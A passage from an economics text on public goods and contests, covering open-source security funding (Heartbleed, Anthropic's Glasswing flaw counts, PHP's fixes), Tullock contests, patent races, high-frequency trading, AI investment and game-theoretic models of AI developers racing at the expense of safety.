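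The problem is worst when players are identical and cannot talk to each other. In practice, people can agree to take turns or pay someone to do the work. They can also wait to see whether anybody else has started, although waiting is dangerous if attackers are looking for the same flaw.

### Group size

Olson expected larger groups to fall further short of the best amount of a public good. He made an exception for "privileged" groups, in which at least one member gains enough from the good to pay for it alone. Suppose checking a shared program for flaws costs $100,000 and is worth $300,000 to a large cloud company and $30,000 to each of nine smaller users. The cloud company will pay for the check, and the other nine will free ride.

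A privileged group can still get too little. If a second check would be worth $60,000 to the cloud company and $6,000 to each of the other nine, it would be worth $114,000 to the group. It costs $100,000, so the group should have it, but no member will buy it alone.

Whether larger groups are also less safe depends on how efforts combine. Suppose efforts add up, so that each user loses 100 ÷ *X* to failures when the group works *X* days in total, and each user also loses 1 for every day they work. A single user would work 10 days. Groups of four and of a hundred would also work 10 days in total, although the best totals for them would be 20 and 100. The group of a hundred falls much further short of its best total, as Olson predicted, but it is no less safe than a single user.

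Varian finds that when the parties differ, adding more of them makes a total-effort system more reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who can do the work easily. It makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because a larger group is also more likely to include someone who finds the work hard. Adding parties to a best-effort system can make it more or less reliable. If the parties are all alike, they wait longer for one another to act, but a larger group is also more likely to include one with so much at stake that everyone knows who will act.

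LaCroix and Mohseni (2020), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, asked when AI researchers would follow a voluntary code of ethics. In their model, 100 researchers work in groups of up to 20, such as laboratories. A researcher who follows the code gives up part of what they have. If enough members of a group follow it, the group is safe. If too few do, there is some chance that every member loses a share of what they have, including those who followed the code. Researchers mostly copy whichever choice seems to leave researchers better off, but they sometimes switch at random.

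Following the code therefore helps only when it tips the group over the threshold. Suppose at least half the members must follow it, and a member expects each of the others to do so with a probability of one half. That member's choice then decides the outcome 38% of the time in a group of five and 18% of the time in a group of twenty. If failure would make each member lose, on average, half of what they have, following the code is worthwhile as long as it takes less than 19% of what a member has in the small group, or less than 9% in the large one.

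LaCroix and Mohseni found that cooperation does better in small groups, when it requires little sacrifice, and when people believe that failure is likely and would be harmful. Even then, it is fragile. In many of their settings, the population can settle on either only some people following the code or nobody following it. Settings where it always settles on everyone following the code are rare.

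They recommend that codes cover individual laboratories or professional bodies rather than the whole world, and that they start with a few modest demands. They also suggest that overstating the danger may do less harm than understating it. That advice is risky, because people who catch an expert exaggerating may ignore the next warning.

The advice about small groups comes from a model in which a group that fails harms only its own members, an assumption that may not hold for the most serious risks. In the model, dividing researchers into smaller groups also divides the harm, until a researcher in a group of one determines their own outcome and has nobody to free ride on. But if one laboratory's failure can hurt people everywhere, making laboratories smaller does not reduce the number of people at risk. LaCroix and Mohseni describe their results as tentative hypotheses to combine with evidence,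 and the hypothesis about small groups is reasonable for local harms, such as those from a careless study at one university.

### Many users and few maintainers

Open-source software, which anyone may read, use and change, is a good test of these ideas because a program can have millions of users and only a few maintainers. OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts much of the traffic on the web, had one full-time developer in 2014. Steve Marquess, who raised money for the project, said it received about $2,000 a year in donations.

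That April the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL. The code did not check the length of a certain kind of request, so an attacker could send a short message and receive up to 64 kilobytes of the server's memory, perhaps including passwords or encryption keys. The flaw had been in the published code for about two years when two teams, one at Google and one at the Finnish company Codenomicon, found it independently.

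Many of the companies that relied on OpenSSL could each have easily paid for a thorough check on its own and gained by it, so they were a privileged group. One explanation for their failure to act is the volunteer's dilemma, in which each company holds back because so many others could act. Another is that they didn't know how little money the project had. This second explanation deserves some weight because Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others pledged millions of dollars to such projects within weeks of the news. It was certainly imprudent of the companies to use the code for so long without paying, whether or not it was unfair.

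AI has since made it much cheaper to look for flaws. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that on CyberGym, an academic test of finding flaws, language models went from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its strongest models for this purpose. The company also searches open-source software itself. Anthropic (2026) published these counts for 2 November:

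| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

More than 3,000 of the reports went straight to maintainers without the outside check, so some of them may be false alarms.

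The security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Since early September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 flaws were with maintainers and not yet marked as fixed. Anthropic's own summary for the same day gives 629 fixes instead of 217, and the reason for the difference is unclear. Maintainers had fixed about 4% or 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, depending on which figure is right.

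That is a large gap, though some of VulnCheck's comparisons exaggerate it. Comparing the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings is unfair because maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has told them about. Many of the reports were also recent, and patches take time. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that outsiders can see only the open-source part of the project. When a partner such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly fixes a flaw it found in its own products, the ledger does not include the fix.

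The programming language PHP shows what the gap can look like from the maintainers' side. About 70% of websites use PHP, according to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026). On 21 October 2026, the project released fixes for two critical flaws that could let a stranger run code on a server. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that a developer had seen the first signs of one flaw in 2024, when nobody knew how an attacker could use it. The security team worked out several possible fixes, but each had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to many third-party extensions. The team made decisions by consensus but could not agree, and it had few people who understood that part of the code. Work stopped and restarted for months.

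On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif and OpenAI separately reported that the fault was exploitable. The Foundation's security staff then made it their first priority and eventually worked on it around the clock.

### Finding, fixing and installing

A software flaw does harm until somebody finds it, somebody repairs it, and the people who run the software install the repair. Contributions do not combine in the same way for all three jobs.

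Finding any single flaw is a best-effort task, because one good report is enough. The history of the PHP fault fits the volunteer's dilemma rather well, since nobody found a way to exploit it for two years and then two organisations did on the same day. The more than 1,600 duplicates that VulnCheck counted in Anthropic's ledger also fit. But a large program has many flaws, and different searchers find different ones, so their efforts partly add up across the whole program.

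Searchers now also have private reasons to look. An AI company that finds a famous flaw gets publicity and can show customers what its models can do. There will probably be enough volunteers for this job in the next few years.

Fixing flaws is mostly a total-effort task, even though everyone can use one correct patch, as in a best-effort task. Most users cannot write the patch themselves. They can only pay the few people who can, whose hours add up across all the flaws waiting to be fixed. Each user is therefore tempted to let someone else pay. Paying alone makes sense for a user with enough at stake, but funding a maintainer's routine work brings no publicity.

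Money was only part of the problem at PHP, and more funding would not have removed two other obstacles. The team decided by consensus, which gives each member a veto, and Hirshleifer associated vetoes with the weakest-link rule. A repair that needs changes to many separate extensions follows the same rule, because one extension whose author does nothing can spoil it. The PHP Foundation has since reported that the team is moving to majority decisions.

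Large numbers of easily made security reports can slow repairs. Daubois (2026) writes in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that AI has made reports much easier to produce and that PHP receives far more of them. Between July and mid-October, the team published 15 confirmed flaws and closed 106 reports that were mistaken, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. Ruling out a false report can take as long as confirming a real one. By the time of VulnCheck's review, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had judged 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic. They had rejected 19 and rated the other six as minor.

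A maintainer's attention is a commons, like Hardin's pasture, and the sender of a report bears little of the burden of handling it. Anthropic's new scanning service asks maintainers to opt in, which at least lets them decide how much they can take on, but it also leaves them with more of the work of checking reports.

AI could also help with repairs, though the evidence so far is mixed. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked two models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to patch six serious and complicated flaws, deliberately chosen as hard cases. The models seldom closed every route of attack without changing how the program behaved. The companies that make them have both released stronger models since. People also write incomplete patches. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in November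 2026 PHP had to fix one of its October patches.

The imbalance between finding and fixing matters because attackers look for flaws too. In Varian's model of an attacker and a defender, the side whose effort costs less relative to its stake has the advantage. If that is the defender, it does just enough to make the attacker give up. If it is the attacker, the defender has to make its maximum effort and the attacks continue anyway. AI makes searching easier for both sides, but only the defender also has to repair the flaws. So far there is little sign that attackers have benefited from the flaws Anthropic found. VulnCheck traced the discovery of 442 published flaws to the company and knew of attacks using only two.

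Installing a fix is often a weakest-link task inside one organisation, because an intruder may need only one neglected server to reach the rest. Between organisations, the benefit is mostly private. A shop that updates its website protects that website even if no other shop does the same. Other website owners benefit a little, since criminals use captured servers to attack others, but the shop has its own reason to update and does not need to wait for them. Unrelated website owners are therefore not in an assurance game, and those who fail to update mostly endanger themselves and their customers.

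Many owners still fail to install repairs. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported that attempts to use the PHP flaws began on 17 October, four days before the fixes came out, and became widespread soon after the release. Many servers were running outdated versions. A published repair shows attackers where the flaw was, so an owner who does not install it can be in more danger than before.

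For systems that depend on their weakest link, Varian recommends a negligence rule. A court sets a standard of care, and a party that falls below it has to pay for the others' losses if the system fails. The standard also tells everyone what to expect of the others, which is what players in an assurance game most need to know. A duty to install critical fixes within a set number of days would be one such rule. It would be harder to apply to the owners of old systems. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* notes that PHP 8.1 and earlier versions get no official fix, so owners of systems running them first have to move to a newer version, and some of their programs may not run on it.

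## Waste from competing for a prize

In what economists call a contest, everyone puts in effort to win a prize, but only some win. For example, two companies may hire lobbyists to win the same government contract, even though they can see that much of their spending will cancel out. By contrast, when ten companies search the same program for the same flaw, they duplicate one another's work by accident and would gladly avoid it.

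### The Tullock contest

The standard model of a contest, which the economist Gordon Tullock popularized in 1980, works like a raffle. Each company buys as many tickets as it likes at a price of 1 each, one ticket wins the prize, and nobody gets a refund. A company's chance of winning therefore equals its share of the total spending.

Suppose two companies compete for a prize of 100. If each spends 1, each has an even chance and gains 49 on average. But a company that expects its rival to spend 1 does better by spending 9, which gives it a 90% chance of winning and an average gain of 81. The rival then has a reason to spend more too.

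The Nash equilibrium is for each company to spend 25, because neither can then do better by changing its spending alone. If its rival spends 25, a company gains 25 on average by spending 25, 24.5 by spending 30 and 24.4 by spending 20. Together the companies spend 50, but their chances of winning are the same as when each spent 1.

The general result follows from the value of one more ticket. Suppose the rivals have bought *T* tickets in total and one company holds a share *s* of them. A new ticket has a chance of about 1 ÷ *T* of winning, but it also makes every existing ticket slightly less likely to win, including the company's own. That costs the company *s* ÷ *T*, so the new ticket raises its overall chance by (1 − *s*) ÷ *T*. If the prize is worth *V*, the company will keep buying until the last ticket is worth just what it costs:

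*V* × (1 − *s*) ÷ *T* = 1, or *T* = *V* × (1 − *s*).

With *n* equal rivals, each holds a share of 1 ÷ *n*. Together they spend (*n* − 1) × *V* ÷ *n*, and each spends (*n* − 1) × *V* ÷ *n*². For a prize of 100:

| Number of rivals | Each spends | Together they spend | Each gains on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 75 | 6.25 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

Each rival spends less as the number of rivals grows, but their total spending rises. They would all be better off if they agreed to spend almost nothing and leave the outcome to chance.

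But a company's best choice here depends on what its rival does, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma. If it expects the rival to spend 25, it should spend 25 too, but if it expects 64, it should spend only 16. If it expects 100 or more, it should stay out.

The formula gives the amount that rivals spend, which is not always the amount they waste. Lobbyists who cancel out one another's work produce nothing for anyone else and could have done something useful instead. But if two companies compete by writing better software, their customers benefit. The formula can also leave out harms, as when a race to build something raises a risk that everyone shares.

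### How much of the prize rivals use up

Economists often call the prize in a contest a "rent", meaning income beyond what is needed to get someone to do the work. "Rent dissipation" is the share of the prize that the rivals use up in competing for it. In the table, this share is 50% with two rivals and 90% with ten.

Total spending approaches 100% of the prize's value when there are many small rivals, because each has few tickets of its own to devalue by buying another. A small rival gains from buying another ticket as long as total spending is noticeably below the value of the prize, so somebody keeps buying until the total almost reaches that value. A company that already holds half the tickets stops much sooner, because half of a new ticket's chance of winning is taken from the tickets it already has.

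Rivals also use up a smaller share of the prize when one of them values it more than the other. If the contract is worth 100 to one company and 25 to the other, the first spends 16 and the second 4, for a total of 20, compared with 50 when it is worth 100 to both.

Many real contests have several rounds, and an early win can make an even contest uneven. Suppose two companies compete over successive generations of a product, each generation is a raffle, and the first company to win two takes the prize of 100. In the first round each spends about 16. The winner of that round has 75 at stake in the second, since winning brings 100 and losing leads to an even final round worth 25 on average. The other company has only 25 at stake, because winning only gets it into that final round.

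So the leader spends 14 in the second round and the other company spends about 5. The leader wins that round three times out of four and takes the prize 88% of the time. Over all the rounds, the two companies spend 64 on average, which is more than in a single raffle but well below 100. Economists call this the discouragement effect, because the company that is behind gets discouraged and spends less, which lets the leader spend less too.

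Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* that two rivals spend less, on average, than the prize is worth in any contest that can end after a finite number of rounds. In some contests, a gap between spending and the value of the prize remains however long the contest lasts. One example is a tug-of-war, in which a company must get a certain number of wins ahead to take the prize. Even if that number is very large, a company that is far enough behind more or less gives up.

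The gap almost disappears when leads are easy to lose. Suppose the prize goes to the first company to win a certain number of rounds in a row. One defeat then wipes out the leader's whole advantage, so the company that is behind always has a reason to keep competing. If the required run is long, the two companies together spend nearly the full value of the prize. More generally, Deng and colleagues showed that this happens in exactly the contests where each rival is almost certain to be in a weak position at some point before the end.

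They think markets for new technology can be like this, because a change in the technology reopens the competition. Nokia's lead in simple mobile phones did not survive the smartphone, and Kodak's lead in film did not survive digital cameras. If new methods in AI keep letting laggards overtake the leader, developers may use up nearly all of the profit in competing for it. If an early lead lasts, they will waste less, but their customers may end up depending on one company. A competition authority would probably prefer a market where laggards can overtake the leader, despite the waste.

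### Duplicated research

In a patent race, several firms look for the same invention, and the first to find it gets the exclusive right to sell it. *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), by the economist Glenn Loury, models such a race. Each firm decides at the start how much to invest in research, and a larger investment makes an early discovery more likely. Loury found that when more firms take part, each invests less, but the discovery comes sooner on average.

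A faster discovery may not be worth its cost. Loury found that when research has to reach a certain scale before it becomes productive, too many firms will enter the race, even if the prize equals the full value of the invention to society, because no firm counts the harm its entry does to the others' chances.

An example shows the benefit and the waste. Suppose a discovery is worth 100. Any laboratory can spend 10 trying to make it, and each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success. If several laboratories succeed, one of them gets the patent by luck.

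| Laboratories trying | Chance that at least one succeeds | Average value minus total cost | Average gain for each laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 75% | 55 | 27.5 |
| 3 | 88% | 57.5 | 19.2 |
| 4 | 94% | 53.8 | 13.4 |
| 6 | 98% | 38.4 | 6.4 |
| 9 | 99.8% | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 99.9% | −0.1 | −0.01 |

Three laboratories are better than one when nobody knows which attempt will work, even though two of the three will turn out to have been unnecessary. Research is therefore not wasteful merely because several teams are doing it. But a fourth laboratory can still expect to gain 13.4 by joining, and others will follow until there are nine, by which point the race has used up most of the value of the discovery.

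Extra attempts insure against failure only if they differ. If all the laboratories use the same method, so that either all succeed or all fail, a second attempt adds nothing. Four laboratories would still enter, since each could expect to gain 2.5, and a fifth would break even. The more similar AI developers' models, data and training methods are, the closer they are to this case.

The example also assumes that the winner keeps the discovery's full value. Usually other people benefit too, through lower prices or by learning from the result. If the discovery were worth 400 to society and the winner kept 100, the best number of laboratories would be five. Nine would still be too many unless the discovery were worth more than 5,000 to society.

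Competition can also produce too little research. If rivals could copy the discovery so quickly that the winner kept only 15, a laboratory working alone would expect to receive 7.5 after spending 10. No laboratory would try, even though the discovery would be well worth making.

In *Industrial Structure and the Nature of Innovative Activity* (1980), Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz modelled firms that do research to lower their own production costs. They showed that the firms in an industry may together spend too much on research and still lower their costs too little, because each pays separately to learn much the same thing. The travel agencies in Tsoy's supply chain duplicate safety training in a similar way.

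New products can also destroy the profits of older ones, and an innovator has no reason to consider that loss. The Stanford Economic Review's *The Economics Behind the AI Boom* (2026) applies this argument to AI. It adds that cheap competitors such as the Chinese company DeepSeek may make the race less attractive by shortening the time a leader can charge high prices, or may push every company to develop faster to stay ahead. Part of the lost profit is a gain to customers, however, so lost profit alone does not measure waste.

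### The race for speed in stock trading

Waste in research is hard to measure because even a failed attempt may teach somebody something. It is easier to measure in financial trading. Suppose a trader has a standing offer to sell a share in London for £10.00 when prices jump in Chicago, making the share worth £10.02. The trader tries to cancel the offer while other firms try to accept it. Whoever's message reaches the exchange first wins. Traders call this "sniping", and economists call it latency arbitrage.

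High-speed trading firms all see the same news, and nearly all the reward goes to the one that reacts first. They therefore pay for microwave links between cities, undersea cables and rooftop space at exchanges. Investors gain almost nothing when prices adjust a few millionths of a second sooner.

Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim traced the problem to the design of exchanges in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). Exchanges handle messages one at a time in the order they arrive, so one firm wins even if every firm has the same equipment and reacts at the same moment. Budish, Cramton and Shim estimated that one trade, between a contract on the S&P 500 share index and a fund that tracks the index, was worth about $75 million a year. There are thousands of such trades, but nobody could add up their value, because ordinary market data show only the messages that succeed, which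 makes a race look like any other trade.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, solved this by obtaining the failed messages too. The British financial regulator used its legal powers to get them from the London Stock Exchange. The data contained 2.2 billion messages about the 350 largest British listed companies over 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015. The exchange had recorded the time of each message to within a millionth of a second.

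They counted a race when at least two participants competed for the same share at the same price, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed, all within a very short window, usually about 200 millionths of a second. They then measured what winning was worth by comparing the price in the race with the market price shortly afterwards.

A typical share among the largest 100 had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up 22% of trading in these shares. The average race was worth about £2, and about a fifth of races lost money, but the total was considerable. Six firms won 82% of the races.

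Firms that post standing offers lose money when someone snipes those offers, and they recover it by giving everyone slightly worse prices. The cost is about £42 for every £1 million of shares traded. Aquilina and colleagues calculated that ending the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%. A large pension fund might notice the difference, though someone saving for retirement hardly would.

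The prize was worth about £60 million a year in Britain. Applying the British rate to trading volumes elsewhere gives an estimate of about $5 billion a year for the world's stock markets, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending mainly on how long a race may last. The world figure is rough because other countries' markets work differently. It also leaves out currencies, government bonds and other assets that people trade in the same way.

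The $5 billion is the value of winning, not the amount firms spend on speed. If the race were a Tullock contest between six equal firms, they would spend five-sixths of the prize, or about $4 billion a year. Nobody has measured the real figure, and the model is a poor fit because a Tullock contest works like a raffle, whereas the fastest message nearly always wins this race. Still, the theory of rent dissipation suggests that firms spend a large part of the prize on equipment and engineers.

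Budish and colleagues proposed a remedy that does not require any firm to hold back. Exchanges would collect orders for a fraction of a second and then process them together in a "frequent batch auction". A firm that was a few millionths of a second faster would then rarely gain anything, so it would have little reason to pay for the extra speed. Investors would keep the benefits of electronic trading, which has made buying and selling shares much cheaper than in the 1990s. But the firms that profit from the races have a strong interest in keeping the present rules.

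### Investment in AI

A data centre is more useful to the public than a slightly faster cable. The five largest cloud computing companies will spend more than $1 trillion on AI over 2025 and 2026, according to the *Annual Economic Report 2026* of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. Customers will use much of what these companies build, so the question is how much of the investment exceeds what the benefits justify.

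*The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a BIS working paper, models AI investment as a contest in which a few companies will end up with most of the market. Each company invests partly to serve customers and partly to improve its chance of being one of the winners, and the second motive leads to too much investment overall. Rungcharoenkitkul sets the model's numbers using company accounts and published deals, and estimates that investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level. The estimate rises to around three times the efficient level where demand is less elastic, meaning that customers do not buy much more when prices fall.

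When spending is 1.5 times the efficient level, a third of it is excess. If that applied to the whole $1 trillion, the excess would be over $300 billion in two years.

A small example shows why demand matters. Suppose four companies each own ten equal data centres and divide a total revenue of 100 in proportion to the number they own. One of them can build another data centre for 1.5. If customers will spend 100 on AI whatever the price, the new data centre raises its owner's revenue by 1.8, all of which comes from the other three. The owner gains 0.3, but the four companies together are 1.5 worse off.

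Now suppose demand is more elastic, so lower prices attract enough new business to raise total revenue to 101. The company's revenue rises by 2.1, of which 1.1 comes from its rivals. The four companies together lose only 0.5. The company builds in both cases, but much more of its gain comes from its rivals in the first.

In the first case, customers pay the same 100 as before but can use 41 data centres instead of 40. If the extra computing is worth more than 1.5 to them, society is better off even though the industry has lost money. An agreement between the four companies to stop building would raise their profits but could leave everyone else worse off, as with the competing firms that Olson described.

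Rungcharoenkitkul compares investment with the level that is best for society, so whether investment is excessive depends on what AI will be worth to society, which company accounts cannot show. *AI and the global economy* (BIS, 2026) describes the productivity gains as potentially large but uncertain and uneven. If the gains turn out larger than the model assumes, some of the investment that looks excessive will have been worthwhile.

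The result also depends on why companies invest. Their accounts show how much they spend, but it is an assumption that they are competing for a few dominant positions. The BIS says only that this perception "may" partly explain the race. A company that expected to sell a lot of computing might build just as much. The direction of the result is more believable than the exact figure, because any company that gains partly at its rivals' expense has some reason to build too much.

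### How borrowing makes the waste worse

AI investment is growing faster than the earnings of the companies making it, and they are borrowing to pay for it. If they used past profits instead, overbuilding would mostly hurt their shareholders. In *The AI investment race*, debt makes a collapse more damaging, and the rush to borrow and build early also makes one more likely.

Suppose a company has $100 billion worth of AI chips and owes $60 billion. If its revenue disappoints, it may have to sell chips to repay its lenders. The buyers with the most use for them are other AI companies, which are probably short of money for the same reason. If the chips sell for half their earlier value, selling all of them raises only $50 billion, which is less than the company owes. The sale also lowers the value of other companies' chips, which may force them to sell too. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny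 described such "fire sales" in 1992. They are most severe for specialised equipment, which has few other uses.

Circular financing ties the companies more closely together. For example, a chip maker might invest $10 billion in an AI developer, which agrees to spend $10 billion on the chip maker's products. The money returns to the chip maker as revenue. Such a deal isn't necessarily dishonest, and it can help a promising customer grow. But if the developer fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and a customer. Outsiders may also find it hard to tell how much demand comes from people who want to use AI. The BIS found that companies seldom disclose much about the terms of such deals, and that borrowers risk pledging the same asset to more than one lender.

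*The AI investment race* includes an analysis of how trouble at one company can spread to others through the links between them, particularly when a few companies are at the centre of the network. Lenders and suppliers would share the losses. These losses are a further cost of the contest, and competitors have little reason to count them when they decide how much to build.

The BIS also used the contest model to estimate how much money the AI industry would have left after paying for its investment and debts. The more the companies commit between 2025 and 2030, the less remains. In a bad case, where AI is half as productive as expected and some of the financing disappears, the industry could lose money overall. The estimate counts the industry's revenue, so it leaves out whatever users gain beyond the price they pay.

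Others are less worried. In *Financing the AI boom* (January 2026), the BIS judged that the risks to the economy and the financial system appeared moderate, but that the boom could last only if AI companies met high expectations for their earnings. In *The AI Investment Cycle*, Goswami (2026) argues that investment in a new technology normally runs far ahead of revenue, and that this need not be irrational or end in disaster. Goswami nonetheless sees a trap, because each large company does best to invest heavily whatever the others do, which would make the race a prisoner's dilemma. In a Tullock contest, by contrast, a company that expects its rivals to spend enough does better to spend less or withdraw.

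Both sides have some historical support. The British railway mania of the 1840s and the internet boom of the late 1990s both began with useful inventions, attracted more money than investors could get back, and ended in a slump. The public still used the resulting railways and fibre-optic cables for decades. AI investment may leave less behind if it fails, because chips go out of date within years, although the buildings and power connections will last longer.

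## Races in which everyone shares the risk

The stock traders who race one another waste money but put nobody in danger. A race to build a dangerous technology can combine this waste with free riding, because each developer's speed adds to a danger that everyone shares.

### The first model of an AI race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016) sets out a model that many later ones build on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Luck determines each team's capability, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster. Winning safely is worth 1, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a rival's safe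 win is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, capabilities range from 0 to 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. A team that lowers its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by one point. It also raises the risk of disaster by one point, but this matters to the team only in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. Each team therefore gains by cutting safety as long as safety is above 50%, so both settle at 50%. Each then gets 0.25 on average, half of what it would get if both were fully safe.

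With five teams, the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 80%, because a team that expects to win only a fifth of the time worries less about what happens if it wins. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls to zero.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can increase the risk. If the two teams with an enmity of 1 know each other's capabilities, the risk is 67% instead of 50%, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its safety to stay ahead. This does not settle whether AI companies should be more open about their progress, because the teams in this model choose once and cannot react to one another. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms can react, hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

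### How much risk deters unsafe development

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, asked how dangerous carelessness has to be before developers avoid it. In their basic model, two developers work towards a prize over many rounds. A safe developer takes one step per round. An unsafe developer skips precautions and takes *s* steps per round, but loses everything with probability *p*. Developers also earn a little along the way and pay for their precautions, but these amounts hardly matter if the prize is large enough.

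Suppose *s* is 1.5, safe development takes ten years, and the prize is worth 1,000, or 100 for each year of work. Two safe developers share the prize, so each averages 50 a year. An unsafe developer finishes in under seven years, which makes the prize worth 150 a year. It always beats a safe rival and shares the prize with an unsafe one. After allowing for the risk, the average payoffs per year are:

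| Risk of losing everything | Each, if both are safe | Unsafe developer with a safe rival | Safe developer with an unsafe rival | Each, if both are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 120 | 0 | 60 |
| 60% | 50 | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| 70% | 50 | 45 | 0 | 22.5 |
| 80% | 50 | 30 | 0 | 15 |

At a risk of 20%, the developers are better off if both are unsafe. To find where this changes, let *v* be the value of the prize per round of safe work. Two safe developers get *v* ÷ 2 each, and two unsafe ones get (1 − *p*) × *s* × *v* ÷ 2. Joint safety is therefore better when (1 − *p*) × *s* is less than 1, or

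*p* > 1 − 1 ÷ *s*.

With *s* at 1.5, this means a risk above 33%.

At 60%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 67%, it becomes an assurance game, because an unsafe developer with a safe rival then gets less than 50. Both developers being unsafe is still an equilibrium at 80%, because a developer that switched to safety alone would get 0 instead of 15.

To decide which conduct would prevail, Han and colleagues imagined a population of developers who race in pairs, tend to copy whoever is doing better, and occasionally try something else. Unsafe conduct spreads if one unsafe developer is more likely to convert a safe population than one safe developer is to convert an unsafe one. In a large population, this depends on which conduct earns more against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe developer then gets half of *v* ÷ 2. An unsafe one gets half of (1 − *p*) × *s*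 × *v* plus half of (1 − *p*) × *s* × *v* ÷ 2. The safe developer earns more when 3 × (1 − *p*) × *s* is less than 1, or

*p* > 1 − 1 ÷ (3 × *s*).

With *s* at 1.5, this means a risk above 78%. At 70%, a safe developer averages 25 against such a rival, while an unsafe developer averages about 34. Between 33% and 78%, all the developers would be better off if everyone were safe, but unsafe conduct still spreads. With five developers in each race, the upper limit rises to 94%, because it is more likely that at least one of them is unsafe and wins.

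In this basic version, only the unsafe developer suffers the disaster. Han and colleagues found the same limits when its rivals suffer too, as long as the final prize dominates the other payoffs. A safe developer with an unsafe rival has already lost the race, so in the model it has nothing left to lose. This assumption is hard to accept for a real catastrophe, which could also hurt the losing company's staff.

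The lower limit of 33% is not reassuring, because it counts only the developers' payoffs. If a disaster also hurt the public, joint safety would be better for society at lower risks. The limit also depends on averaging payoffs over time, which makes sense for firms that run one race after another. If the developers cared about winning a single race but not about how soon they won it, joint safety would be better for them at any risk above zero. In that case, by the same test as before, unsafe conduct would spread at risks of up to 67%.

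Starting out safe and then copying whatever the rival did in the previous round doesn't protect a developer in a short race, because the rival's lead after one round decides who wins. Copying works better when the final prize is so distant that earnings along the way matter more. When the prize is that distant and the developers also share the risk of disaster, copying keeps unsafe conduct from spreading at every level of risk where they are better off both being safe.

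*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds developers who punish unsafe rivals by slowing them down, which also slows the punishers. Strong enough punishment removes the dilemma. But where the risk is below the lower limit, very effective punishment also discourages fast development that would have left the developers better off.

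### People in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online and used data from 338 in their main analysis. Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more in that round. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. When it ended, the player who was further ahead won 100 points, worth £2, or the two split the points if they were level.

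A winner who had been unsafe might lose everything they had earned in the race. This risk rose with the share of rounds in which they had been unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules, two players who were always safe would earn 59 points each. Two who were always unsafe would average 61 points each with a maximum risk of 10%, 27 with 60%, and 7 with 90%.

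Participants were nonetheless unsafe most of the time, with rates of 64% in the 10% group and 56% in each of the others. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that a maximum risk of 90% would make people safer than one of 60%, but the two groups differed by only 0.03 standard deviations. The 10% group, which they added later, differed from the others by about a third of a standard deviation, which was barely significant. Participants' willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, did not predict how often they were unsafe.

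The rival's behaviour was a better predictor. When the rival had just acted unsafely, the odds that a participant would do the same were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on which other factors the analysis included. In another analysis, of a type planned in advance, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result was just short of statistical significance.

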